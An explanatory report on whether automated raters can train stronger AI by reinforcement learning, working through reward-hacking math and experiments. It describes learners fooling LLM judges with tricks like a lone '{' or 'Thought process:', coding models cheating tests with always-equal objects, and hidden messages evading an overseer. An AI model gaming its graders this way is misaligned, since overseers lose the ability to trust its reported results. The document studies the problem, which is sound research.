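# Can an automated rater be smart enough to train a more capable AI system by reinforcement learning?

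## The claim and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions numerically and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Large language models (LLMs) first learn to produce text by predicting the next word across huge collections of writing, then imitate some good example answers. Developers use reinforcement learning late in training, after these two stages. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that imitation alone falls short because qualities such as tone or safety rarely have one correct answer that a model could copy, and because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

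Training needs far more scores than people can supply by hand, so another model usually does the scoring. One view is that this model must be much smarter than the system in training, because the system will otherwise learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. For a frontier system, meaning one of the most capable in existence, no much smarter model is available. If that view is right, developers cannot rely on this kind of training for their best systems.

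### Once round the training loop

In this report, the learner is the system being trained, and the rater is any automated system whose scores serve as the learner's reward. (Technical papers call the learner a policy and write it π, where π(y|x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x.) Each round of training starts with a prompt, such as a request to fix a bug. The learner writes several answers, drawn at random according to its probabilities, and the rater gives each one a numerical score. An update adjusts the learner's weights so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the rest less likely. Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm developers most often use for this, also limits how much a single update can change the learner.

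The update uses only the rater's score, so an answer that scored well because the rater misread it has the same effect on the weights as one that scored well because it was good. The learner's answers also change during training, so in the thousandth round the rater may be scoring answers that look little like those in the first. Scoring answers as the learner changes is called online rating. In offline rating, the rater scores a fixed set of examples before training begins.

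Raters come in two main kinds. A reward model is a rater that developers fit to people's choices. Annotators see a prompt x with two answers and pick the better one; write y_w for the winner and y_l for the loser. Liu and colleagues take an example from a public dataset, where the prompt asks about the president of South Africa. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the annotator preferred that. To turn many such choices into a scoring function r(x, y), developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

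$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Fitting the reward model means choosing r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising this loss over the n comparisons:

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

If the model scores the winner two points above the loser, it gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.88 and the pair adds about 0.13 to the sum. If it scores the winner two points below the loser, the probability is 0.12 and the pair adds about 2.13. The fitting process therefore adjusts scores most strongly on pairs where the model scores the loser far above the winner.

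Under this loss, scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Adding ten points to every answer's score leaves the loss unchanged, so "too high" always means too high compared with other answers to the same prompt. The loss also has no term for kinds of answer that were missing from the compared pairs. In the South African example, the second answer was more accurate, but it was also longer and more cautious, so the pair doesn't show why it won. A reward model that learned to favour length would fit that pair just as well.

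Developers build a reward model from an existing language model by replacing the layer that predicts words with a small component that outputs a single number. In the simplest version, that number is a weighted sum of the values in the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer. For a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, that representation is a list of 4,096 values.

An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt to score or accept outputs. It needs no comparison data and no new component. Developers write the standard in the prompt in ordinary words, perhaps with a reference answer or a list of criteria. The judge then writes a verdict, which a program converts into a reward. A judge's mistakes come from how it reads the instructions and the answer, which the learner wrote, whereas a reward model's mistakes come largely from which comparisons people made and what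 the model learned from them.

### Score, true reward and the gap between them

The true reward is the quality that the trainers want. They use a rater because they can seldom compute the true reward directly. Experiments substitute problems with known answers, or a stronger "gold" rater whose verdicts are treated as correct. An exploitable flaw is a kind of output that the rater scores too high and that the learner can reach in training. Reward hacking is gaining a higher score through such flaws instead of through better work.

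In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used the last term more broadly, for any case in which an easy solution maximises the formal objective but goes against the designer's intent. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess, so it closes its eyes. They also included agents that tamper with the sensor or circuit that computes their reward. This report uses the narrower sense because the argument about smart raters concerns mistakes of judgement.

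When a rater accepts or rejects outputs, the dangerous error is accepting a wrong one. The basic measure of this error is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that the rater accepts. A rater that accepts 20 of 1,000 wrong answers has a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, though this figure depends on which wrong answers were tested.

Trainers also want to know how far the learner has moved from where it started. The usual measure is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence between the learner and a reference model, normally the learner as it stood before reinforcement learning:

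$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the learner and the reference model behave identically. If the learner now always gives an answer that the reference model gave once in a thousand tries, the divergence on that prompt is log 1000, or about 6.9. Many training runs subtract τ times the divergence from the reward r, where τ sets the strength of the penalty, and the learner maximises the expected value of the result. Liu and colleagues explain that without a penalty the learner may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

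The penalty slows that drift, but it doesn't depend on whether an answer is good or merely overrated. The learner that maximises the penalised objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/τ). If two answers are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the rater scores one correctly and the other half a point too high, a fully optimised learner with τ at 0.1 gives the overrated answer about 148 times as often.

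### The argument in four steps

With these terms the claim goes as follows.

1. Training searches for whatever the rater scores too high.
2. A learned rater has such flaws, within the learner's reach, unless it is much smarter than the learner.
3. No much smarter rater exists for a frontier learner.
4. So reinforcement learning against an automated rater is impractical at the frontier.

Roger Dearnaley makes almost exactly this argument in *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, a May 2025 post on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much writing on AI safety appears. He mainly recommends a different method, putting labelled examples of good behaviour into the text from which a model first learns, and discusses the requirement on raters in only a few sentences. He cites surveys and theoretical work on how reinforcement learning goes wrong, but no experiment that compares raters of different ability,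 so the requirement is a reasoned conjecture.

Dearnaley argues that reinforcement learning is inherently adversarial. The learner learns how to get a good rating, and the rater has to ensure that the desired behaviour is the only way to get one. Human raters are expensive, fallible, open to flattery, and less smart than a superhuman learner would be. He writes that an automated rater reliable enough to replace them must "be much smarter than the learner", so that it is unlikely to have flaws the learner can find. Nobody can build such a rater for a frontier learner, so he concludes that the method is impractical for training one.

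The post qualifies this in two ways. A flaw counts only if exploiting it is no harder than doing the work properly, and the rater can have flaws as long as this particular learner can't find them. The second premise therefore compares the rater with the learner instead of setting an absolute standard. A rater that is good enough for one learner could still fail with a stronger one.

In his replies to comments below the post, Dearnaley says that an online rater must run fast, work without human assistance, and cope with arbitrary adversarial shifts in what it rates, well enough to leave no exploitable flaws. Speed is hard to combine with intelligence, since a larger model generally takes longer and costs more for every answer it scores. He contrasts this with labelling a dataset, where the labeller only has to be right about the examples in the set. Offline rating is close to that easier task,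 but he thinks it postpones part of the problem, because the finished learner will produce outputs unlike the rated examples once people start using it. He considers online rating the worse of the two, and says developers typically use it.

The post is about alignment, which means getting a system to act on human values. One reply extends the worry to using reinforcement learning to improve the capabilities of any system at or above human level. The reply makes a possible exception for tasks such as proofs, where a program can check the result exactly.

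The three premises establish at most that training will find some flaws. The conclusion that the method is impractical also requires that exploiting those flaws does serious damage before anyone notices and repairs the rater. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues thought developers could often correct such problems in the relatively simple systems of the day as they arose, without too much harm. They expected the problems to be worse with more complicated reward functions and with agents that act over longer periods, and they noted that an agent that has found an easy source of reward will tend to keep using it.

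Their paper also contains an early version of the requirement. A reward function is normally a static object that cannot respond to attempts to game it, so they suggested making it an agent that would look for situations that the learner rates highly and a human would rate low. They said this agent would have to be "more powerful (in a somewhat subtle sense)" than the learner, but did not explain in what sense.

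### What "smart enough" can mean

There are at least three candidates, and the argument changes depending on which one a reader has in mind.

A rater can be accurate on average, meaning that over a fixed set of outputs it agrees with the true reward most of the time or has a low false-positive rate. People normally establish that one model is smarter than another in this way, by giving both the same tests and comparing the results. This is therefore the natural way to read "smarter" in premise 3, that no much smarter rater exists for a frontier learner. Offline rating also requires roughly this kind of accuracy during training, because the set of examples doesn't change.

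A rater is robust in the worst case, or adversarially robust, if it stays accurate on inputs chosen to cause errors. Premise 1 makes this the relevant standard for online training, because the training process chooses the inputs, and premise 2 is a claim about this kind of robustness. Suppose the judge passes 20 of every 1,000 wrong answers, and all 20 open with the same confident phrase. It rejects 98 per cent of wrong answers on average, but it may reject none from a learner that has picked up the phrase.

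Amodei and colleagues gave two reasons to expect flaws of this sort. Neural networks can be fooled by inputs designed for that purpose, and a learned reward over a space with very many dimensions can be hacked if its value is absurdly high along even one of them. They also argued that a workable hack becomes much more likely as the agent and its available strategies grow more complex, which supports judging the rater relative to the learner. None of this shows that a much smarter rater would be free of flaws.

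The conclusion follows only if "smarter" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. If premise 2 is about resistance to being fooled and premise 3 is about general ability, the argument doesn't apply to a rater that is no more able than the learner but much harder to fool. A far more able rater would still be no help if it were easy to fool. The argument therefore depends largely on whether greater general ability also makes a rater harder to fool, which is a question for experiment.

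A rater can also be better informed than the learner about the particular output it is scoring. In *Informed oversight*, an entry on the explanatory wiki Arbital, jessicat (2016) assumed an overseer B that is smarter than the agent A and showed that B can still fail. The agent produces an output y, and the overseer wants to reward its true value U(y) but actually gives an estimate B(y). Maximising the estimate amounts to maximising the true value only if A cannot predict where the estimate errs, but A may have had thoughts while producing y that B never had, which could let it predict those errors.

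One of the examples on the Arbital page is a Sudoku puzzle. A solves it and hands over part of the solution, and B must determine whether that part belongs to some complete solution. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions it finds differ from A's, so they don't show whether A's part can be completed. In another example, B is supposed to reward pictures of cats with no secret message hidden in the pixels. If B can't detect such messages, it must score pictures the same with or without them, so the reward gives A no incentive to leave them out.

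A commenter on the entry pointed out that the two cases differ. In the Sudoku case, A could justify its answer by showing the whole grid, and B could easily reward it for doing so. But there is no short proof that a picture is clean, only a proof that it isn't, and A gains nothing by proving that it isn't.

These examples bear on the "unless" in premise 2, because being much smarter is not enough to make a rater safe, whether or not it is necessary. They also weaken premise 3, because a rater can gain information without gaining intelligence. The approach suggested in the entry is to let B see A's thought processes, which requires understanding something about how A works. Taylor (2016) listed informed oversight among eight research topics and focused on the learner, asking how to train a system to act in ways that help an intelligent overseer, such as a human, assess its performance accurately.

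## How training finds the outputs a rater scores too high

Premise 1 says that training searches for whatever the rater scores too high. For training with a KL penalty of strength τ, a short calculation shows where that search ends. (Many papers write β instead of τ.)

### Where full optimisation ends

Take a single prompt, and suppose training has found the best possible trade-off between score and penalty. Moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another then cannot improve the total. Extra probability on answer y brings in r(x,y) of score and costs τ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) of penalty, plus a constant that is the same for every answer. The net gain must be equal for all answers, because otherwise a further shift of probability would still pay:

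$$r(x,y) - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)} = c$$

Solving for the new probability gives the rule already stated for a fully optimised learner:

$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{ref}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, derive the same form with Lagrange multipliers and call it an exponential tilting of the old distribution. Full training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends only on its score.

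Suppose a flawed kind of answer makes up 1 in 10,000 of the learner's outputs before training, and the rater wrongly scores it 10 points above all the others, which score the same. Write p for the starting share and Δ for the over-scoring. After training, the odds of a flawed answer are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\Delta/\tau}$$

At τ = 1 the factor is e^10, or about 22,000. The odds of a flawed answer are then 2.2 to 1, so flawed answers make up 69 per cent of outputs. The learner gains about 6.9 points of score from this and incurs a penalty of about 5.7 points. At τ = 2 the factor is only e^5, or about 148, and flawed answers make up 1.5 per cent of outputs.

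This rater would have been 99.99 per cent accurate in a test on the learner's original outputs. After training at τ = 1, the same rater misjudges 69 per cent of the learner's outputs, because training has shifted the learner towards the outputs that the rater gets wrong.

Flawed answers take half of all outputs when Δ reaches τ ln((1 − p)/p). With the same 10-point flaw, different starting shares give these results:

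| Share before training | Share after, τ = 1 | Share after, τ = 2 | Over-scoring needed to take half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.2% | 0.015% | 13.8τ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | 1.5% | 9.2τ |
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | 60% | 4.6τ |

The over-scoring needed for training to find a flaw grows only with the logarithm of the flaw's rarity, so making the flaw 100 times rarer raises the amount needed by about 4.6τ. A more capable learner can need less over-scoring if it is better at writing plausible arguments that fool this rater. If it writes them 1 time in 100 before training, instead of 1 in 10,000, half as much over-scoring is enough.

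The example leaves out correct answers that also score well, which compete with answers that exploit the flaw. If a judge gives 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, training multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, right or wrong, so full training preserves the ratio between them. If the learner already solves a task half the time, exploiting answers that start at 1 in 10,000 outputs end at no more than about 1 in 5,000. If it solves the task only once in 10,000 tries, they end up as common as real solutions. The learner's ability therefore matters in two ways, because it affects both how often the learner exploits the flaw and how often it solves the task. Dearnaley's qualification is that a flaw counts only if exploiting it is no harder than working properly, and in this calculation "harder" means rarer among the starting outputs.

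### A flaw has to turn up before training can reinforce it

The formula raises the probability of every over-scored answer, however rare. Real training works from samples, so an update can only reinforce an answer that the learner has written. A run of 300 steps with 256 answers per step produces 76,800 answers. A flaw that affects 1 in 10,000 answers should appear about eight times, and one that affects 1 in 10 million will almost certainly not appear.

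In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used runs of that size to train a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The only reward came from an LLM judge that compared the model's answers with a reference. They looked at 14 known tricks that some judges accept as correct, such as answering with a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". For each trick, they calculated what they call exposure, which is the share of the model's outputs that used the trick multiplied by the trick's false-positive rate with that judge. Multiplying exposure by the 256 outputs in the first step gives the expected number of rewarded uses in that step.

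The unmodified learner used any of these tricks in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers, and three control runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted each trick in 0.3, 1.2 or 4 per cent of the learner's fine-tuning examples. The learner then exploited the judge in 12 of their 36 main runs. The trick it exploited first had the highest exposure, measured in rewarded uses per step, in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6. The learner never came to exploit a trick with an exposure below 1.92, and the tricks it did exploit had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times beforehand.

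In six further runs, the researchers planted only two tricks, chosen so that exposure predicted one would win and a single factor predicted the other. Exposure predicted the winner correctly in all six. In four of these runs, the judge accepted the winning trick less often than the other, but it won because the learner produced it about four to six times as often.

The learner exploited the judges only on hard problems, where they accepted about a fifth of its answers early in training, compared with nearly two thirds on easy problems. The training algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. A trick that passes 63 per cent of the time therefore does much better than honest attempts at hard problems, which mostly fail, but only about as well as honest attempts at easy ones, which mostly succeed. Training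 reinforced an accepted trick about 2.6 times as strongly on a hard problem as on an easy one.

Exposure predicted which trick came first, but not which one lasted. In four runs, the trick that came first had the lower false-positive rate, and in three of those the other trick had replaced it by the end. This is expected from the tilting formula, where a trick's starting share is only a multiplier but its score is in the exponent. However, the runs had no KL penalty, so they test how exploitation starts, not the end point in the table. They also used only one small learner and planted the tricks far above their natural rate. A larger model might find flaws that nobody has listed.

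### Choosing the highest score also chooses error

Selecting answers by score favours overrated ones, even when no weights change. In best-of-n sampling, the learner writes n answers, the rater scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The score is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the rater's error.

Suppose a rater's score is the sum of an answer's true quality V and an error X, which are independent and both follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers then scores about 4.6 on average, of which about 2.3 points are true quality and 2.3 are error. The errors average zero over all the answers, but picking the highest score favors answers with large positive errors. With a more accurate rater, whose errors have half the spread, the chosen answer's true quality rises to about 2.9 and its error falls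 to about 0.7.

Best-of-n with n = 1,000 moves the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most 5.9. According to Nathan Lambert's online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, training that changes the weights moves a learner much further. The effect of stronger selection therefore matters, and it depends on how quickly the rater's errors become rarer as they get larger.

When V and X both follow bell curves, the chance of an error falls very fast as its size grows, so a high score most likely combines a fairly good answer with a fairly large error. A score of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to come from V = 5 and X = 5 as from V = 0 and X = 10. But if the chance of an error larger than x falls only as 1/x³, V = 0 and X = 10 becomes about 17,000 times as likely as V = 5 and X = 5. Statisticians call such an error heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme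 value shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both cases for answers that score above a threshold, assuming that error is independent of true reward. If the error has a heavy enough tail, their average true reward falls back to what it would be without selection as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward instead grows without bound.

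Heavy tails also undermine the KL penalty. In the earlier example, where the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, scores above 1,000 have a starting probability of about one in a billion. Raising that to 1 in 100 adds at least 10 points to the average score and produces a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the probability of scores above a million to 1 in 100,000 adds at least as much and produces a divergence of only 0.0003. A learner can therefore get an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to its starting point, with almost no change in true reward. In this case Z in the tilting formula is infinite, so the penalised objective has no optimum. Training won't necessarily settle on such a learner, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both keep growing.

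They looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 30,000 random token sequences and of 16,000 texts written by a language model looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched adversarially for sequences that the larger model scores highly. A learner that used the best sequence found for 1 per cent of its outputs would raise its average score by only about 0.03 points, at a divergence of 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so rare extreme scores may still exist.

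This result helps trainers only if the errors are also independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues say they probably are not. In one of their examples, the rater scores very good and very bad answers exactly right and middling answers with a random error. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores all go to middling answers, because only they can have a large positive error. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence between error and quality explains why true quality fell as training went on in earlier experiments.

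Bounding the score rules out heavy tails, and the score from a judge that only accepts or rejects is already bounded. But such a judge still gives the maximum score to every wrong answer it accepts, and the tricks that Lyu and colleagues studied worked against this kind of judge.

### How demanding a flawless score is

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a trainer can be sure that a higher score never means lower true reward. It defines two reward functions as hackable, relative to a set of possible learners, if they rank any two learners in the set in opposite orders, and as unhackable otherwise.

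Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each with a true value of 1. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse result above a better one, although it gives some unequal results the same score. A score that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth more, so the pair of true reward and score is hackable.

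The main theorem shows that few scores are as harmless as the two-room one. If the set of possible learners includes every small adjustment of the action probabilities around some learner, then an unhackable score must either be the same for all the learners or rank them exactly as the true reward does. This is because a learner's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so every reward function defines a direction of improvement in the space of those frequencies. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in the frequencies raises one reward and lowers the other. The result also holds among learners that already score close to the maximum, because they too can be adjusted slightly in every direction.

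The proof assumes finitely many situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. It does not show which learners training will reach. The result changes if the list of possible learners is finite, because then there is always a score that is unhackable without being constant or equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second theorem by excluding the degenerate case where the learners' action frequencies all lie on one line.

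The main theorem is too general to settle the argument about smart raters. It applies to every rater whose ranking is imperfect, including one far more capable than the learner, so it gives no reason to think that extra intelligence would remove the problem. The definition of a hackable score also treats swapping the order of two nearly equal learners the same as a disaster. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict and that a hackable score is far from certain to lead to hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), by Laidlaw and colleagues, gives a looser definition. It starts from a score that correlates with the true reward, and counts that score as hackable only if the learner that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the learner did at the start. This is closer to what a developer would worry about, and whether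 it happens depends partly on how large the score's flaws are.

### Whether more capable learners exploit more

The classic evidence comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which tested nine deliberately imperfect reward formulas in four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers varied the learner's ability, mostly through the size of its neural network, but also through training time, action precision and observation quality. With five of the nine formulas, more capable learners ended with lower true reward. In four of those five, the decline came with a sudden change of strategy.

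In one traffic task, the true aim was short commutes, but the formula rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car smoothly onto the highway. Larger ones learned to stop it on the ramp, which kept the main road moving fast but left the car's passengers stuck. But in the game Riverraid, where the formula rewarded survival and penalised shooting, larger networks manoeuvred better, survived longer and also earned a higher true score. The formula and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases, including several where the learner hacked the formula, so a good correlation on ordinary behaviour does not rule out hacking.

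These were small control networks trained on fixed formulas. More recently, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tested language models that wrote programs. The reward came from an incomplete set of automatic tests that left three ways to cheat, such as returning an object that compares as equal to anything. As a 14-billion-parameter model trained, the share of these tests it passed rose to 0.86, while the share it passed on a complete set peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12. The researchers report that larger models began to reason explicitly about the tests and how to satisfy them.

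Their follow-up runs show that training finds a flaw again faster once the learner has exploited it. When they closed two of the three loopholes, cheating moved to the one still open. When they switched to the complete tests for 80 steps, the rate of cheating fell to 3 per cent. After they brought back the flawed tests, the rate reached 25 per cent in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

Other recent evidence on learner size is mixed. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), which trained learners of two sizes against LLM judges, size had an effect under some conditions but not others. Two sizes are too few to rule out a threshold like the ones Pan and colleagues saw. *SpecBench* (2026), by contrast, found that stronger coding agents have a smaller gap between their scores on tests they can see and on hidden tests of the same program. Nearly all the agents do well on the visible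 tests, but stronger ones do much better on the hidden tests, though the gap never reaches zero.

The review *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not infer an effect of scale from comparisons between finished models, because the models also differ in training, prompting and architecture. It cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6 per cent of cases, while R1-Zero, a related model trained further with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent.

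The calculation with the accept-or-reject judge allows for both trends. A stronger learner can write more answers that fool a rater, and it can also solve more tasks honestly. If the rater stays fixed, the first effect should matter most on tasks the learner still can't do properly, and the second on tasks it has become able to do.

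## Whether a larger or more accurate rater is exploited less

Under Premise 2, a rater needs a large lead over the learner. But the lead may matter less than how well the rater tells good outputs from bad ones, whichever learner wrote them. If so, developers could reduce exploitation by improving the rater, even if it never gets far ahead of the learner. Testing which factor matters more requires experiments that vary the rater and the learner separately.

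### The gold-rater experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the pattern for most later work. Their gold rater, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the answer it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those choices. They then optimised a learner with 1.2 billion parameters against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold rater, whose scores were never used in the learner's reward.

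One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Choosing among 10 answers, a rater with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge". Choosing among 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 against 0.23 for the sponge. The gold rater gave the tornado −0.34 and the sponge 0.48. Results on a single prompt are erratic, and among 30,000 answers the same rater picked one about a pothole, which the gold rater scored slightly higher than the sponge. Averaged over many prompts, though, the gold score rises smoothly, flattens and then falls as the number of answers grows.

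Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised learner and its starting point. The curves that fitted best were

$$R_{bon}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{RL}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning respectively, where R is the gain in gold score and each method has its own a and b. The coefficient a describes the early gains, and b describes how strongly further optimisation eats into them. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000. They say the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

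The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, which puts the peak at d = a/(2b) with a height of a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper labels a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at

$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R_{RL}(d^*) = b\,e^{a/b-1}$$

Past the peak, further optimisation makes the learner worse while its score from the small rater keeps rising. Best-of-n loses its entire gain at twice the peak distance, and reinforcement learning loses its gain at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

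The earlier bell-curve example can't explain the fall, because it never produces one. Gao and colleagues link the coefficient a to the kind of waste in that example, where selection favours independent error. They attribute the fall, and most of b, to outputs unlike those they fitted the rater on. For example, a rater might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

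### Rater size, learner size and the KL penalty

In the reinforcement learning runs, a was nearly the same for every rater, while b fell smoothly as the raters grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of their parameter count. Because b appears in an exponent, modest changes in it have large effects. For illustration, with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4. Cutting b to 0.4 raises the peak gain to 1.79 and moves it to a divergence of 20. A larger rater therefore allowed more training before the decline and produced a better learner at the peak. Gao and colleagues interpret the falling b as a smooth improvement in robustness.

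The trend did not change at the point where rater and learner were the same size. Most of the raters were much smaller than the learner, and optimising against them still raised the gold score for a while. This fits poorly with a strict reading of premise 2, on which only a much smarter rater is useful. But the small raters had learned from the verdicts of a 6-billion-parameter model, so part of their judgement came from a model larger than the learner. The largest rater was also only 2.5 times the learner's size, so the results don't show what a much larger rater would do.

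Comparing learners of different sizes tests more directly whether the rater's lead over the learner matters. Gao and colleagues optimised learners of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, 100 and 500 times the rater's size, against the same 12-million-parameter rater. The larger learner gained less, having started from a better position, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The difference between the small rater's score and the gold score was also nearly the same for both. A 3-billion-parameter rater gave similar results. If the rater's lead were decisive, the larger learner's gold score should have started to fall at a lower KL divergence.

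However, they tested only two learner sizes and warn that neither learner was capable enough to manipulate a rater on purpose. They expect their curves may not hold for systems that can.

At any given divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the small rater's score but did not measurably raise the gold score. The penalty affected the gold score much as stopping training early did. This agrees with the tilting formula, in which the penalty does not distinguish good answers from overrated ones. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend heavily on training settings.

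Their formula also suggests an alternative to a larger rater. Suppose the developers collect fresh comparisons and fit a new rater k times during training, using each rater for 1/k of the distance. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by b·d·log k. Four rounds instead of one would add about 1.4bd. Their paper does not test this calculation experimentally, and it must fail for large k because the formula does not hold over very short distances.

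*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that have no separate rater and train the learner directly on recorded comparisons. It used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. In these experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length when they extrapolated, which may be one reason small raters are easier to exploit.

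### How much accuracy more comparisons can buy

Size may matter mostly because larger raters predict the gold rater's choices better. Gao and colleagues suspected that two raters with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whether they achieved it with more parameters or more data, and found weak evidence for this. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, raters of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

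Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far more data can go. They prove an upper limit on the gain in true reward for a simplified model, in which the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

A set of M comparisons carries information about at most 2M answers. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, about 2pM of those are relevant to it. The best of N draws from a bell curve lies only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, so more data helps very slowly. Doubling the limit that the data imposes means raising 2pM to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

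To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold rater with 70 billion parameters and trained raters with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest rater with best-of-n sampling, √log M accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in the highest gold score reached. But log M accounted for 99.0 per cent, so the experiment is better evidence that growth is slow than that it follows the exact formula. M itself accounted for only 57 per cent. The pattern held when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. They selected or reweighted existing answers without updating a learner's weights, so the raters never scored answers that the original learner would practically never write.

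Under the same limit, the divergence that a rater can support grows only with the logarithm of its data, so a developer who collects ten times as many comparisons can train only slightly longer.

### Twelve pairings of judge and learner

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, an October 2026 paper by Haosen Wang, varies both the learner and the judge to separate the effect of the judge's own quality from that of its lead over the learner. The learners were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After brief fine-tuning, they solved 33 and 61 per cent, respectively, of 200 held-out grade-school mathematics problems. Each judge saw a problem and the learner's solution, without a reference answer, and answered Yes or No to whether the final answer was correct. The reward measured how strongly the judge favoured Yes. Wang trained the smaller learner against seven judges and the larger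 against five, for 150 to 250 steps with no KL penalty.

Before training, Wang set each judge's acceptance threshold so that it passed 80 per cent of the learner's correct answers. During training, Wang tracked the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers the judge accepted. The depth of hacking is the rise from the starting rate to the average rate over steps 101 to 150, as a fraction of the largest rise possible. A judge that accepts 20 per cent of wrong answers at the start and averages 60 per cent over those steps has a depth of 0.5.

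Three of the judges had about 15 times as many parameters as the smaller learner:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 16% | 47% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28% | 76% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 27% | 89% | 0.85 |

The learner fooled every judge, even when the judge was fifteen times larger, and judges of nearly the same size differed widely in how deeply they were fooled. Within each of the three model families, though, the learner fooled the larger judge less deeply than the smaller one. The difference was largest for Qwen, where the depth was 0.82 for the judge with 3 billion parameters and 0.37 for the one with 7 billion.

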